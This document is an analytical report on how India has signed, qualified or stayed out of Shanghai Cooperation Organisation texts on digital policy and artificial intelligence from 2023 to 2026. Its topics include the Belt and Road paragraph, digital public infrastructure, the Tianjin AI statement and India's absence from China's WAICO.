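# India's positions on AI and digital governance in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

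## How does the SCO agree on statements, and how does India stay out of parts of them?

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) is an intergovernmental body of ten Eurasian states: Belarus, China, India, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded it in Shanghai in June 2001. Its leaders meet once a year and issue a declaration on terrorism, trade, the internet and, more recently, artificial intelligence. These declarations are the main public record of what India has agreed to on digital matters in the SCO. They need careful reading because India's prime minister signs the whole text but India withholds its support from certain paragraphs.

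India became an SCO observer in 2005 and a full member at the Astana summit in June 2017, according to the Ministry of External Affairs' *Brief on India-SCO Cooperation*. Pakistan joined at the same summit. Their joint entry brought the Kashmir dispute into the organisation, and India's best-known reservation stems from that dispute. Iran joined in 2023 and Belarus in 2024.

The Council of Heads of State, the highest SCO body, adopts the summit declaration. The host country chairs it, and the chair normally rotates in Russian alphabetical order. Kazakhstan therefore took over from India in 2023, followed by China (*Kitai* in Russian), Kyrgyzstan and, since September 2026, Pakistan. Foreign ministers usually review the drafts about a month before the summit. A separate council of prime ministers also meets yearly and handles the budget and economic cooperation.

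### Consensus without a vote

Article 16 of the *Charter of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, which the founding states signed in 2002, sets the rule for all these bodies. They make decisions without a vote, and a decision passes if no member objects while the body is considering it. The only exception is a decision to suspend or expel a member, in which that member has no say. A member may also put its own opinion on a particular point on record without stopping the decision. If a member has no interest in a cooperation project, the others can go ahead without it, and it can join later.

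The leaders signed a protocol amending the Charter at Bishkek in September 2026. *SCO leaders sign documents on cooperation at Bishkek summit* (2026), from Belarus's state news agency BelTA, lists changes concerning two new security centres, a new category of partner states and official status for English, but none to the decision rule.

India can therefore, in principle, veto any sentence, as can China and Russia. But if a government vetoed every paragraph it disliked, the summit would soon have no declaration. Members also have the milder right to put a separate opinion on record. The declarations of 2023 to 2026 include no such opinion from India, though it may have recorded one that they do not reproduce. India's reservations appear instead in the wording, mostly in the choice of who is the subject of a sentence.

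India has occasionally stayed out of an entire text. In June 2025 the SCO issued a statement against Israel's strikes on Iran, and India's foreign ministry said India had taken no part in the decision, according to The Wire's *After June Rebuff, India Backs SCO Statement Condemning Israeli, US Strikes* (2025). Two and a half months later India signed a summit declaration that condemned both Israel and the United States for attacking Iran, without officially explaining the change. The leaders' separate statement on AI from the same summit opens by naming nine members, but not India, in the translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

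### The Belt and Road paragraph

The clearest case of selective support inside a declaration is the paragraph on the Belt and Road Initiative (BRI), China's programme of infrastructure and connectivity projects abroad. Most sentences in an SCO declaration have "the Member States" as their subject, but the BRI paragraph names the supporting countries individually. In the SCO's *New Delhi Declaration of the Council of Heads of State* (2023), Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan reaffirm their support for the BRI and note the work to link it with the Eurasian Economic Union, a Russian-led trade bloc. Of the eight signatories, only India and China, whose programme it is, are missing from the list. Any copy of the declaration that includes India among the supporters differs from the SCO's own file.

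The same six had backed the BRI in almost the same words at Samarkand in 2022, as the Indian newspaper The Northlines (2023) showed by quoting both paragraphs. In the SCO's *Astana Declaration of the Council of Heads of State* (2024), the list grew to eight with the addition of Belarus and Iran, which had only just joined the SCO. The same eight appear in the SCO's Tianjin declaration, *上海合作组织成员国元首理事会天津宣言* (2025), and its Bishkek declaration, *上海合作组织二十五周年比什凯克宣言* (2026). The list grew because of these new members, not because pressure on India increased or China won over doubters. From 2022 to 2026, every member that took part in the declaration supported the BRI in this way except China and India.

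The BRI's China–Pakistan Economic Corridor crosses the part of Kashmir that Pakistan controls and India claims, which India Weekly described as a major reason for India's opposition to the BRI. The Indian government holds that the corridor violates India's sovereignty and territorial integrity. Prime Minister Narendra Modi tends to make the point without mentioning Kashmir. At Bishkek, according to the prime minister's website, PMIndia (2026), he said that India supports connectivity that links markets and helps trade, and that such efforts should respect the sovereignty and territorial integrity of nations. He had said much the same in 2023. Article 2 of the Charter lists both principles, so this wording lets India present its refusal as loyalty to the SCO's own rules. Pakistan uses the same summits to promote the corridor. ISAS (2023), a Singapore research institute on South Asia, quotes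 Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif telling the 2023 meeting that it could be "a force multiplier" for connectivity and stability in the region.

Outlook India's *At SCO Summit In Bishkek, India Draws A Red Line* (2026) presents as news something India does every year, and does quietly. The BRI paragraph contains no Indian objection and no phrase such as "except India", so a reader who does not know the membership could miss India's absence. The drawback for India is that it lets praise for the BRI stand in a document its prime minister signs every year, including in 2023, when India held the chair. One objection is enough to stop a text, so India has presumably decided that removing the paragraph is not worth a fight over the whole declaration.

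### "Interested" members

A second formula gives the reader less information because it doesn't name any members. In the New Delhi declaration, the leaders called for carrying out the SCO Economic Development Strategy 2030, "adopted by interested Member States". According to The Wire's *Wary of Chinese Phrasing, India Doesn’t Sign SCO’s Economic Development Strategy* (2023), India was the member that had not adopted it. The idea came from Tajikistan's president, Emomali Rahmon, in 2017. But The Wire's unnamed sources said the final text had "too many Chinese catchphrases" and references to President Xi Jinping's policies, including his Global Development Initiative.

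There is good evidence that India stayed out. The odd wording implies that some member did, and The Wire reported the same Indian position again in 2025. The reason is less certain because it comes from unnamed sources. ISAS repeats it with the word "reportedly", which adds little support. The SCO had not published the strategy at the time, so outsiders could not check how closely its wording resembled China's.

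The wording has changed since then, as has the wording on a planned SCO development bank, for which the drafters used the same formula. The 2025 and 2026 entries below are translated from the Chinese.

| Summit | Economic Development Strategy 2030 | SCO development bank |
|---|---|---|
| New Delhi, 2023 | Strategy "adopted by interested Member States" | No mention |
| Astana, 2024 | Strategy "adopted by the interested sides"; a later sentence on its action plan has no qualifier | All members favour further consultations |
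| Tianjin, 2025 | Action plan adopted by "relevant" states | "Relevant" members decide to establish the bank |
| Bishkek, 2026 | All members "will continue to implement" the strategy | All members note progress by "relevant" members |

The change from "interested" to "relevant" is only a matter of translation. The Chinese word is 有关, roughly "concerned" or "relevant", and English-language reports on the Tianjin declaration rendered it as "interested". English had no official standing in the SCO before the Charter amendments of 2026, and the New Delhi file carries the label "Unofficial translation". (PMIndia lists the new status of English among Indian initiatives that "find place in the Bishkek Declaration". The Chinese text of that declaration does not mention it. The change is in the separate protocol on the Charter.)

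The missing qualifier in 2026 is harder to explain. Read literally, the Chinese text commits India to carrying out a strategy that it refused to sign three years earlier. India may have changed its position, but PMIndia's account of the summit contains nothing about the strategy, and such a reversal would be an odd omission. I think loose drafting is more likely, and it has a precedent. At Astana, the leaders limited the strategy to "interested sides" but, one paragraph later, had all the member states stress the importance of its action plan.

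The Russian and Chinese texts also have equal standing, so a word missing from the Chinese text is not enough to show that India changed its policy.

In the case of the development bank, the qualifier appeared when members moved from discussing the bank to deciding on it. China first proposed the bank in 2010 (Xin, 2025, *China pushes for Shanghai Cooperation Organization development bank to boost regional financing*). At Astana in 2024, all the member states, including India, favoured more consultations. A year later, at Tianjin, only the "relevant" members decided to establish it. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, nevertheless presented the bank as approved by the organisation after ten years of deliberation, as did the headline of The Pioneer's *SCO summit approves setting up of Development Bank*. The Kyrgyz state agency's report, Kabar's *SCO member states to establish their own Development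 Bank* (2025), has a similar headline, but its text correctly attributes the commitment to the "interested states".

The Wire found it unclear in 2025 whether India was one of the "interested" members, and the Bishkek declaration does not settle this. India is unlikely to oppose Chinese-led lending as such, since it is the second-largest shareholder in the China-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The word "interested", which the leaders also use for settling trade in national currencies, could reflect any member's reluctance. Readers can infer India's position on the BRI from its absence among the named supporters, but they need outside reporting to learn whether it is an "interested" member.

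### Two slogans in one sentence

India sometimes accepts Chinese wording and gets some of its own placed next to it. The Chinese phrase is "community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi's best-known slogans, and the Indian one is "One Earth, One Family, One Future", the theme of India's 2023 G20 presidency. The two are compatible. *Riding Two Horses* (2023), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, had already observed that India's "One Future" was in tune with China's "shared future".

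The New Delhi declaration contains only the Chinese idea, translated as "community of the common destiny of humanity". This is a little surprising, since India was in the chair. The Wire's sources said India refused the economic strategy because of its Chinese catchphrases, yet on the same day India signed the declaration, which contains a famous one. Perhaps India objected to the amount of such language in the strategy, or to the economic commitments that came with it. The Indian diplomat Kanwal Sibal (2023), in *SCO*, wrote of members looking for "bridging formulations", and the sentence containing the Chinese phrase opens with one, "Taking into account the views of the Member States".

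India's slogan entered the SCO's statements at Astana in 2024 and has shared a sentence with China's ever since. The sentence gives China's more weight. In the Tianjin and Bishkek texts, the members reaffirm the relevance of building the community in China's slogan, but only of holding dialogue on India's theme. In 2024 the sentence still opened with words about members' views, which the Chinese texts of 2025 and 2026 omit. So India gained a place for its slogan while the language around China's became firmer. This may have been a trade, but the wording alone cannot prove it.

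### What India signs without a qualifier

The sentences on control of the internet contain none of these devices. Cyber sovereignty is the principle that each state has the right to govern the internet within its borders, for instance by deciding which services may operate there and under what rules. It is usually contrasted with the multistakeholder approach, in which companies, researchers and civil society take part in governance alongside governments. In the New Delhi declaration, the member states endorse the "sovereign right of states to manage" the internet "in their national segment". The Astana wording is nearly identical, and the Chinese texts of 2025 and 2026 use the term cyber sovereignty (网络主权). At Bishkek, the members also applied the principle to satellite internet, declaring that anyone who offers it in a member state without that state's permission violates international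 telecommunications law.

"The Member States" includes India in all of these sentences. India's signature does not prove enthusiasm, since Article 16 only requires a member not to object. But India knew how to have its name left out of a paragraph and did not do so here.

India would rather spread the idea of digital public infrastructure (DPI), which means shared digital systems for identity, payments and documents on which governments and companies can build their own services. A bank, for example, can check a new customer's identity through the common system instead of building its own. India's own set of such systems, India Stack, includes Aadhaar (digital identity for residents), UPI (transfers between bank accounts) and DigiLocker (storage for official documents). In the four summit declarations from 2023 to 2026, DPI appears only once, at Astana, where the members support it as a means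 to "digital financial inclusion". It is missing even from the main declaration of India's own summit, where India put its digital agenda into a separate statement.

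## What did India's 2023 chairmanship achieve on digital policy?

India used its 2023 chairmanship to put digital public infrastructure (DPI) on the SCO's agenda. The SCO's digital ministers adopted a paper on DPI in May, but the leaders issued a declaration and a separate statement on digital transformation in July, and neither uses the term. India also secured the permanent chair of a working group on startups. Three years later, there is no clear evidence that any other SCO member has adopted part of India Stack as its own system. The existing cooperation came from India's direct dealings with Central Asian governments.

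India chaired the SCO from the Samarkand summit on 16 September 2022 until the video summit on 4 July 2023. Its theme was "SECURE", an acronym that covered security, the economy, connectivity, unity, respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, and the environment. Technology appeared instead in a second list, the five new pillars of cooperation that Modi presented at the 2023 summit: startups and innovation, traditional medicine, youth empowerment, digital inclusion, and shared Buddhist heritage.

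The pillars differed considerably in substance. Business Standard's *Delhi declaration, 2 joint statements adopted in India's presidency* reported on the post-summit briefing by Vinay Kwatra, then foreign secretary, the most senior official in India's foreign ministry. He named two new SCO bodies, one for startups and one for traditional medicine. For digital inclusion he named no new body, only a ministerial initiative on DPI and a first report on members' policies for digital financial inclusion.

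### What the ministers adopted in May

The SCO's information and communication technology ministers met by video on 13 May 2023. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, asked the other members to "assess, evaluate and adopt India Stack", according to Business Standard's *SCO digital ministers adopt India's proposal to adopt digital public infra* (2023). He argued that shared public systems give more people access to technology and spread the gains from digital growth.

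Vaishnaw also argued for interoperability, meaning that one country's systems can work with another's. For example, a traveller could use their payment app to scan a shop's payment code abroad. Vaishnaw said the ministers had recognised the need for an organisation to set common standards.

Accounts of the decision vary. In a news agency report carried by PSU Watch, *SCO member states unanimously adopt India's proposal on Digital Public Infra*, Vaishnaw announced that the members had "unanimously adopted" India's proposal for DPI as the right way to deploy digital technology. Business Standard reported that the members had backed the adoption of India's own systems, and it named Aadhaar, UPI and DigiLocker. The difference matters because a government can easily agree that shared digital systems are useful without wanting India's.

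The SCO Secretariat's note on the meeting describes a much more modest outcome. It lists AI and information security among the topics, but the only decision it records is to start a regular exchange of experience on digital development, "in particular" on DPI. It does not mention India Stack or a standards organisation.

The ministers did adopt a document, the "Concept for the Development of Digital Public Infrastructure", dated New Delhi, 13 May 2023. Delegations noted its adoption in the communiqué of the SCO prime ministers' meeting in Islamabad on 15–16 October 2024, in a passage that the Afghan news agency Pajhwok reproduced. S. Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, attended for India (SCO, 2024). The rest of the Concept's title concerns spreading digital technologies among the population and promoting innovation. Kwatra had described the DPI initiative in nearly the same words, so he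 was almost certainly referring to this paper. The Concept is hard to find in public, and its title doesn't show whether it calls for any government action.

According to the communiqué, "interested Member states", which it does not name, adopted India's proposal. India had used the same wording to stay out of the SCO's economic strategy, and here it apparently let other members stay out.

The phrase may have a more innocent explanation. Iran and Belarus became members after May 2023, so by the Islamabad meeting the SCO had two members that could not have taken part in adopting the Concept, and the drafters may have wanted wording that allowed for this. The phrase also does not prove Vaishnaw wrong. An SCO decision needs only the absence of an objection, so "unanimously" could be true in the sense that no minister opposed the paper, though it would still be misleading if some ministers had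 declined to take part.

### What the leaders signed in July

SCO leaders adopted three texts on 4 July: the New Delhi Declaration, a statement on radicalisation, and a statement on cooperation in digital transformation. The digital statement is short, and much of it would suit India Stack well.

The members use their firmest language on payments, where they "strongly support" bringing digital solutions into finance, including digital payments, and sharing what has worked. They intend to make public services more predictable and better fitted to each citizen, "with the prospect of" moving to paperless dealings, which is roughly what DigiLocker is for. They also call for more work on affordable digital infrastructure and interoperability.

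Digital identity is missing, which is a large gap from India's point of view because much of the rest of India Stack relies on Aadhaar. The passage on data also lacks detail. The members observe that the growing number of internet users creates a mass of data that needs "robust protection and analysis", and that such analysis could help with economic policy, health and education. They do not say who may hold the data or whether it may leave the country. Their only promise on security is to take it into account as they spread digital services.

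The statement sets no deadline or budget, creates no body and refers to no national system, so any of the eight governments could sign it without changing its policies.

The New Delhi Declaration adds little. The leaders express concern about a growing digital divide and list the digital economy among the priority areas for cooperation. The sentence containing that list also mentions the economic strategy that India had refused to join.

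Artificial intelligence does not appear in either text, although the ministers had discussed it in May. At the summit, Modi offered to share Bhashini, India's AI-based language platform, to remove language barriers within the SCO, according to the transcript on PMIndia. The offer had an obvious use in an organisation that then worked in Russian and Chinese, but the leaders did not mention it in either text.

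Kwatra told reporters the same day that "almost all leaders" had echoed the DPI proposal. This is compatible with the texts, because he was describing speeches, and officials normally settle most of the wording before the leaders speak. But if support was that wide, it is odd that India, as chair, did not get the term into a statement on a subject it had chosen itself.

The drafting may have been too far along, but the seven weeks between the ministers' meeting and the summit should have been enough to add a phrase that nobody objected to, even though SCO texts have to work in both Russian and Chinese.

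A member may have objected, and one objection is enough to block agreement. Kwatra's "almost" and the later reference to "interested" members are both consistent with this, and Vaishnaw had tied the idea closely to Indian products, which could have put some governments off. But all the members endorsed DPI as a means to digital financial inclusion at Astana a year later, so any objection in 2023 either did not last or concerned India's paper rather than the idea.

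The term was also still fairly new in diplomacy. The G20's digital ministers reached their own consensus on DPI on 19 August 2023, according to UNDP's *G20 Digital Ministers Recognize Digital Public Infrastructure as an Accelerator* (2023), six weeks after the SCO summit. The SCO's drafters may have preferred plainer words such as "digital infrastructure" and "digital payments", and India may have thought these good enough. Neither Kwatra's briefing nor the texts establish why the term was omitted, and no government seems to have explained it publicly.

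### The working group on startups

India's most durable gain was becoming permanent chair of the SCO's Special Working Group on Startups and Innovation. India had proposed the group in 2020, and all the members agreed to create it at Samarkand on 16 September 2022, according to Startup India, the Indian government's programme for new companies. India took the SCO chair that same day. The working group's rules, which the members approved in 2023, make India the group's chair whichever country leads the SCO. Twenty-five representatives from nine member states attended the group's first meeting later that year.

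The group grew out of startup forums that India had already been running. The 2020 and 2021 forums took place online. Startup India says the second had more than 5,800 participants, including 169 startups from five SCO members that showed their products. The third, in New Delhi on 11 April 2023, was the first held in person and included a workshop and a visit to a startup incubator at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. India also ran a three-month online mentoring course for founders.

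These are attendance figures. Startup India's account of the forums includes no figures for investment raised, companies entering another member's market or deals between founders, which are the results one would want from such a programme.

It is also unclear how active the group has remained. According to ThePrint, India planned in March 2024 to host the group's second meeting that November and a fifth startup forum in January 2025, but there is no public confirmation that either took place. In October 2024 Jaishankar said that the members had welcomed the results of the forum and the working group, as quoted in Business Standard's *SCO meet*. He added that DPI and digital inclusion were "becoming part of SCO cooperation framework". The Islamabad communiqué gives his claim some support, since the prime ministers mentioned the Concept, but they noted only that interested members had adopted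 it.

### Has any SCO member taken up India Stack?

India has found more interest in its digital systems elsewhere. On 29 July 2026 Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and information technology, told parliament that India had signed memorandums with 24 countries on sharing these systems, according to IANS's *India strengthens global digital cooperation through DPI partnerships with 24 countries* (2026). The memorandums provide for training, feasibility studies and pilot projects, so a country that has signed one does not necessarily run Indian software. The most advanced cases Prasada described were Kenya, which has signed an agreement to implement DigiLocker, and Cuba, where work on a basic version has begun. He said that Laos, Seychelles, Venezuela, Armenia, Fiji, Guyana and Colombia were in talks about Indian systems.

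None of these is an SCO member. The report does not list all 24 countries, so the others could include one, but a minister promoting the programme's progress would have had good reason to mention Russia or Kazakhstan if either were among them.

The pattern for payments is similar. According to an official fact sheet of June 2026, summarised in IANS's *India Emerges as Global Leader in Digital Infrastructure* (2026), UPI is available in more than eight countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, France, Mauritius and Sri Lanka. Nepal and Bhutan had accepted UPI codes by May 2023. Nepal and Sri Lanka were then SCO "dialogue partners", a status below membership, but both are neighbours of India with close ties to it, and there is no sign that the SCO influenced their decisions.

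The licence fee does not explain members' lack of interest. According to PSU Watch, India was offering its technology to other governments for free in 2023, but expected Indian startups and systems integrators (firms that install software and connect it to existing systems) to earn money from the work.

SCO members came closest to a commitment in another forum. On 6 June 2025 India's foreign minister met those of Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan in New Delhi. All but Turkmenistan belong to the SCO. In Asia-Plus' *Joint Statement of 4th India-Central Asia Dialogue (June 06, 2025)* (2025), the Central Asian ministers specifically note the importance of India Stack, and India agrees to help their countries develop DPI. This is more specific than anything the SCO's leaders signed in 2023. Such wording is presumably easier to get in this forum because India convenes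 it and China, Russia and Pakistan are not in it. India's promise is still only an offer of help, with no project, sum or date.

Uzbekistan has since gone further. When Modi visited Tashkent on 30 August 2026, shortly before the Bishkek summit, India and Uzbekistan announced a commercial agreement between the international arm of the company that runs UPI and Uzbekistan's National Interbank Processing Centre, according to PMIndia.

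The agreement is narrow. It will let users of Indian UPI apps pay shops in Uzbekistan by scanning UZQR, the country's national payment code. This is useful for Indian visitors, but Uzbekistan keeps its own code, and the announcement includes no provision for Uzbek customers to use UPI. PMIndia gives no start date for the service.

The SCO had no visible part in this either. Modi listed DPI among the areas of cooperation that day, but PMIndia's *Joint Statement during the State Visit of Prime Minister Narendra Modi* (2026) contains neither "DPI" nor "UPI". In its paragraph on the SCO, the two leaders praise the organisation as a platform for security, trade, investment and culture but do not mention digital matters. They also welcome Tashkent's first IT Park, which Uzbekistan set up in 2019 on an Indian model. But the park is not part of India Stack, and it predates India's chairmanship.

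The 2023 meetings may have helped by making officials in Tashkent more familiar with Indian systems, though no one involved appears to have said so. The Uzbek agreement is a small example of the interoperability Vaishnaw had argued for, with one country's apps reading another's code. Two payment operators arranged it between themselves, without the common standards organisation he said the SCO needed.

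## What has India accepted and declined on AI since 2023?

India has signed every SCO summit declaration since 2024, including the passages on AI, and it very probably joined the memorandum on AI that members signed at Bishkek in 2026. It did not join the leaders' separate AI statement at Tianjin in 2025 or the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China and 28 other countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. No public record shows whether India joined the SCO's plan for regional data centres.

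### Astana, 2024

The leaders' texts of 2023 did not mention AI, so the record begins with the Astana summit of 4 July 2024, where Jaishankar represented India and read out Modi's remarks. According to PMIndia's *PM's remarks at the Meeting of the SCO Council*, Modi mentioned AI in one short sentence, saying that it and cybersecurity "raise crucial issues of their own". He did not name the issues, though he had just asked for "more trust and transparency" in the digital era.

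He said more about DPI. He said India had shown that DPI and digital financial inclusion could make a "huge difference", and that both gave SCO members and partners room to cooperate.

The declaration suited him well enough because it also linked DPI to financial inclusion. The leaders stressed the need to develop and apply AI while working together to prevent harm, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China’s Global AI Body*. Any government could agree to that without changing its policies.

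### Tianjin, 2025

A year later AI took up much more of the summit, and India signed one text on it but not another.

In the main declaration, which Modi signed, the members affirm that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, citing a UN General Assembly resolution. This principle is politically pointed because the United States has been tightening its controls on exports of advanced chips since 2022. But it does not oblige any country to sell chips or models to another.

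The members also promise to guard jointly against the risks of AI and to make it safer, more controllable, more transparent and fairer. They support carrying out a roadmap for AI cooperation dated Chengdu, 12 June 2025, without limiting that support to "interested members". The roadmap implements an earlier cooperation plan that the member states had adopted, according to the SCO's deputy secretary-general, Oleg Kopylov (China Daily, 2025). However, the members only "take note" of proposals for an SCO mechanism on AI cooperation and a Central Asian AI centre in Dushanbe, diplomatic wording that usually acknowledges an idea without backing it.

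The leaders' separate statement on AI is the text India did not join. The SCO's official Russian version lists the same nine countries as the English translation, so India's absence is not a translator's slip. The nine intend to:

- link their AI infrastructure projects
- train specialists and exchange research
- promote investment in AI, partly through the SCO's association of banks
- bring their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards closer together.

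The last item is probably the most sensitive. Technical standards are the specifications that let different companies' systems work together, and a country whose firms already meet them has a head start in selling to other countries. The statement makes cooperation on AI applications and support for investment projects explicitly voluntary. Its passage on rules and standards refers to respect for state sovereignty but includes no such opt-out.

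The nine also welcome China's AI capacity-building plan for developing countries and "other initiatives" of SCO members on AI. That phrase is broad enough to cover WAICO, which China had proposed that summer. India does not seem to have explained its absence, so it is unclear whether any of these passages was the reason.

In a third Tianjin text, a statement on science and innovation, SCO leaders support joint AI research projects, shared laboratories and trials of AI in farming, energy, education and health, all voluntary. The statement opens in the name of the member states' leaders and does not list countries, so it appears to include India. If so, India was willing to do AI research with the other members and objected to something narrower.

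I would not rely heavily on this, because the same statement cites as one of its foundations the SCO's Economic Development Strategy 2030, which India had refused to adopt. Either India accepted the reference or the drafters were careless about which countries they included.

The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported that the SCO's members, including India, had said they were ready to work together on the risks of AI. This is true of the declaration but not of the AI statement.

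In his speech at the 2025 SCO summit in Tianjin, Modi mentioned neither AI nor digital public infrastructure (DPI). In the full text, published as *India's SCO Vision is Security, Connectivity, Opportunity* (Modi, 2025), he briefly recalls "digital inclusion" as one of the themes of India's 2023 chairmanship. Much of the speech, given four months after the attack at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, was about terrorism. According to the official summary, narendramodi.in's *Prime Minister participates in the 25th SCO Summit in Tianjin, China*, he spoke about startups and innovation and welcomed a new SCO centre that deals with cybersecurity.

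### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Before the Tianjin summit, unnamed Indian officials said India was open to deeper dialogue on AI governance and might endorse wording in the SCO declaration welcoming the new body, but would not commit to joining it. One added that India could press for international norms without being a member. Outlook Business took this account from the Economic Times.

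The officials were right about membership, but the wording they expected never appeared. Neither the Tianjin declaration nor the nine-country statement mentions WAICO by name, so India did not have to give it the mild public welcome that its officials had been prepared to accept.

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. No country had formally announced its membership before then, according to the Reuters report *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (Bu, Chen and Chen, 2026). The founders include eight of the SCO's ten members: Belarus, China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Lingua Sinica's list of all 29 founders includes the same eight.

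Eight more countries, including Iran, joined soon afterwards. So the 37 members listed in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, include every SCO member except India. The same nine SCO members put their names to the Tianjin AI statement, which makes it much harder to treat India's absence from the statement as an accident of drafting.

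WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. It works on training, technical standards, open-source software and support for the UN's work on AI. Any state may join, and the council may admit non-members as observers. Observer status would suit India's stated preference for dialogue without membership, but there is no sign that India has asked for it.

China's case for WAICO starts from the fact that most developing countries lack the computing power, chips, data and trained people to build advanced AI, and have had little say in rules that richer countries discuss among themselves. In his speech to the 2026 conference, printed in People's Daily (2026), President Xi Jinping called for open-source technology, shared benefits and a fair system of global governance, and promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. The founding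 agreement ties the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter, as China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) noted, and the UN secretary-general attended the signing.

India could accept most of this in principle, since it had signed the "equal right" sentence at Tianjin. But its delegation to the Shanghai conference was only at joint secretary level, a senior civil service rank well below minister, while Pakistan and Kazakhstan sent deputy prime ministers to the signing. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published in the magazine India's World, attributes India's decision to concern about Chinese influence in critical technologies and to the state of relations between the two countries. This is the magazine's interpretation, and the Indian government has not published its reasons.

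Analysts have given more specific reasons for caution. Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argues that China is focusing on areas where it has an advantage, such as standards and training, and that its openness mainly means spreading Chinese technology. China still restricts AI content and data flows at home. SESEC compares WAICO's pattern to that of the BRI and leaves open whether members will shape the body or end up adopting Chinese-led standards. The comparison would be unwelcome to India, which has kept its name out of the BRI paragraph every year.

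Sameer Patil, also of the Observer Research Foundation, worries about dependence on foreign technology, whether Chinese or American, because "access can be shut down overnight". In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreigners' access to two models made by the American company Anthropic.

Patil's argument is a good reason to build Indian AI but a weaker reason to stay out of WAICO. Indian companies already use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, because they cost much less than American ones. India did not have to join any organisation for companies to do this. A downloaded model also keeps working if relations with China worsen, although updates may stop.

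The concern about standards seems stronger to me. If WAICO's members agree on common specifications, Indian firms may have to meet them in 37 countries, including all of India's SCO partners. But this is also a reason to join, since India can't vote on the specifications from outside. India has to weigh the influence it would gain in the council against the legitimacy its membership would give a Chinese-led body.

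India's own programme has not yet solved the problem. In 2024, the government approved about 103 billion rupees over five years for its IndiaAI Mission, according to The Tribune. In the fiscal year ending in March 2026, it spent only 3.79 billion of the 20 billion rupees allocated for AI, India's World reported.

### Bishkek, 2026

The SCO's leaders met in Bishkek six weeks after the WAICO signing. In their declaration of 1 September, the members call for safe and responsible use of AI. They reject its use to deliberately harm people's life and health, or to damage states' sovereignty, security and territorial integrity.

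The main AI paragraphs from Tianjin were next to those on science and innovation, while the Bishkek clause is in the section on security, between passages on online terrorism and nuclear weapons. India constantly uses the phrase "territorial integrity", so it had little reason to object. The members do not define misuse, so a government might apply the clause to anything from an AI-guided weapon to a chatbot that draws a disputed border in the wrong place. The clause bans no particular system and sets no penalty.

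In the declaration, the parties stress the importance of signing a memorandum of understanding on AI. The best evidence that India signed it is that the Indian foreign ministry listed it among 13 summit outcomes. Chopra (2026), a retired Indian air marshal, relays the ministry's explanation in *SCO Summit Outcomes Vs Expectations* that the memorandum lets India share what it has learned about digital systems and AI, argue for responsible and inclusive use of the technology, and find new technology partners in the SCO. This explanation also suggests that India signed, since the ministry would be unlikely to describe the benefits of a document India had declined to sign.

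The other evidence that India signed the memorandum is weaker. CADE's *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security* reports that "member states" signed it, and the memorandum's title also refers to the member states. But this wording does not prove that India signed, because the Tianjin AI statement bore the name of the whole Council of Heads of State even though India was not part of the statement. No full list of the memorandum's signatories seems to be public. India therefore very likely signed, but this is unconfirmed. Neither the ministry nor CADE describes any obligations for the signatories.

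India's position on the data-centre plan is harder to establish because the SCO does not list the countries that approved it. The plan, officially a "concept", also covers computing capacity and the growth of an AI industry. Officials responsible for information technology approved it in Bishkek on 27 April 2026, according to the SCO's *Meeting of Heads of ICT Agencies and the Artificial Intelligence Forum open* (2026). They agreed that modern infrastructure for storing and processing data was critical for "technological sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to run its digital systems without relying on outsiders.

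The concept then went to the leaders. CADE counts it among the summit's 28 documents, a total also reported in RIA Novosti's *Лидеры ШОС по итогам саммита подписали 28 документов* (2026). BelTA reported only that the concept had been "agreed upon", without naming the parties.

The concept is not among the 13 outcomes that the Indian foreign ministry listed. Chopra reports twelve of them, and the Hindi news site KhabarFast reports the thirteenth, a protocol on fighting crime. The omission might mean that India stayed out of the concept, which would fit its refusal to sign the Tianjin passage on linking AI infrastructure. But the ministry left out more than half of the 28 documents, and India probably did not decline all of those.

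The approval in April also does not show whether India joined, since India could have let the plan pass and left the others to carry it out. Without a list of participants, nobody outside the governments can tell.

The summit account from the prime minister's office (PMIndia, 2026) reports that Modi spoke about technology, innovation and startups, but it does not mention AI or DPI. It notes that the summit produced four memorandums, but not that one of them was about AI. Only India's foreign ministry publicised the AI memorandum, and it is unclear whether India regarded it as a success.

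### China's other offers, and an Uzbek one

China has also created AI bodies for SCO countries without needing the SCO's approval. Xi proposed a China-SCO centre for AI cooperation at a meeting with the organisation's partners in Tianjin on 1 September 2025. By June 2026 the centre had a director, Pan Jingyu, who presented its aims to the SCO's secretary-general, Nurlan Yermekbayev. The SCO (2026) attributed the centre to a decision by "the Chinese side" and said the SCO Secretariat was ready to coordinate with the centre.

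At Bishkek, China announced an international centre for cooperation on AI applications with SCO countries, along with 100 technology projects over three years. CADE does not explain how this centre relates to the first one. As far as I can tell, India has not publicly responded to either centre. It does not need to, because both are Chinese offers that a government can ignore, whereas a new SCO body would require India's acquiescence.

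Uzbekistan made two proposals at Bishkek that concern India more directly. One was for an open, multilingual collection of data for the SCO. India had offered the organisation its AI language platform, Bhashini, in 2023 and could naturally have renewed the offer at Bishkek, but PMIndia's account does not mention a renewed offer.

The other proposal is for closer institutional links between the SCO and WAICO. Nine of the SCO's ten members already belong to WAICO. India does not, so it is the member most likely to block a formal link. India could more easily tolerate a loosely worded paragraph about "interested" members, and the other nine could cooperate through WAICO in any case.

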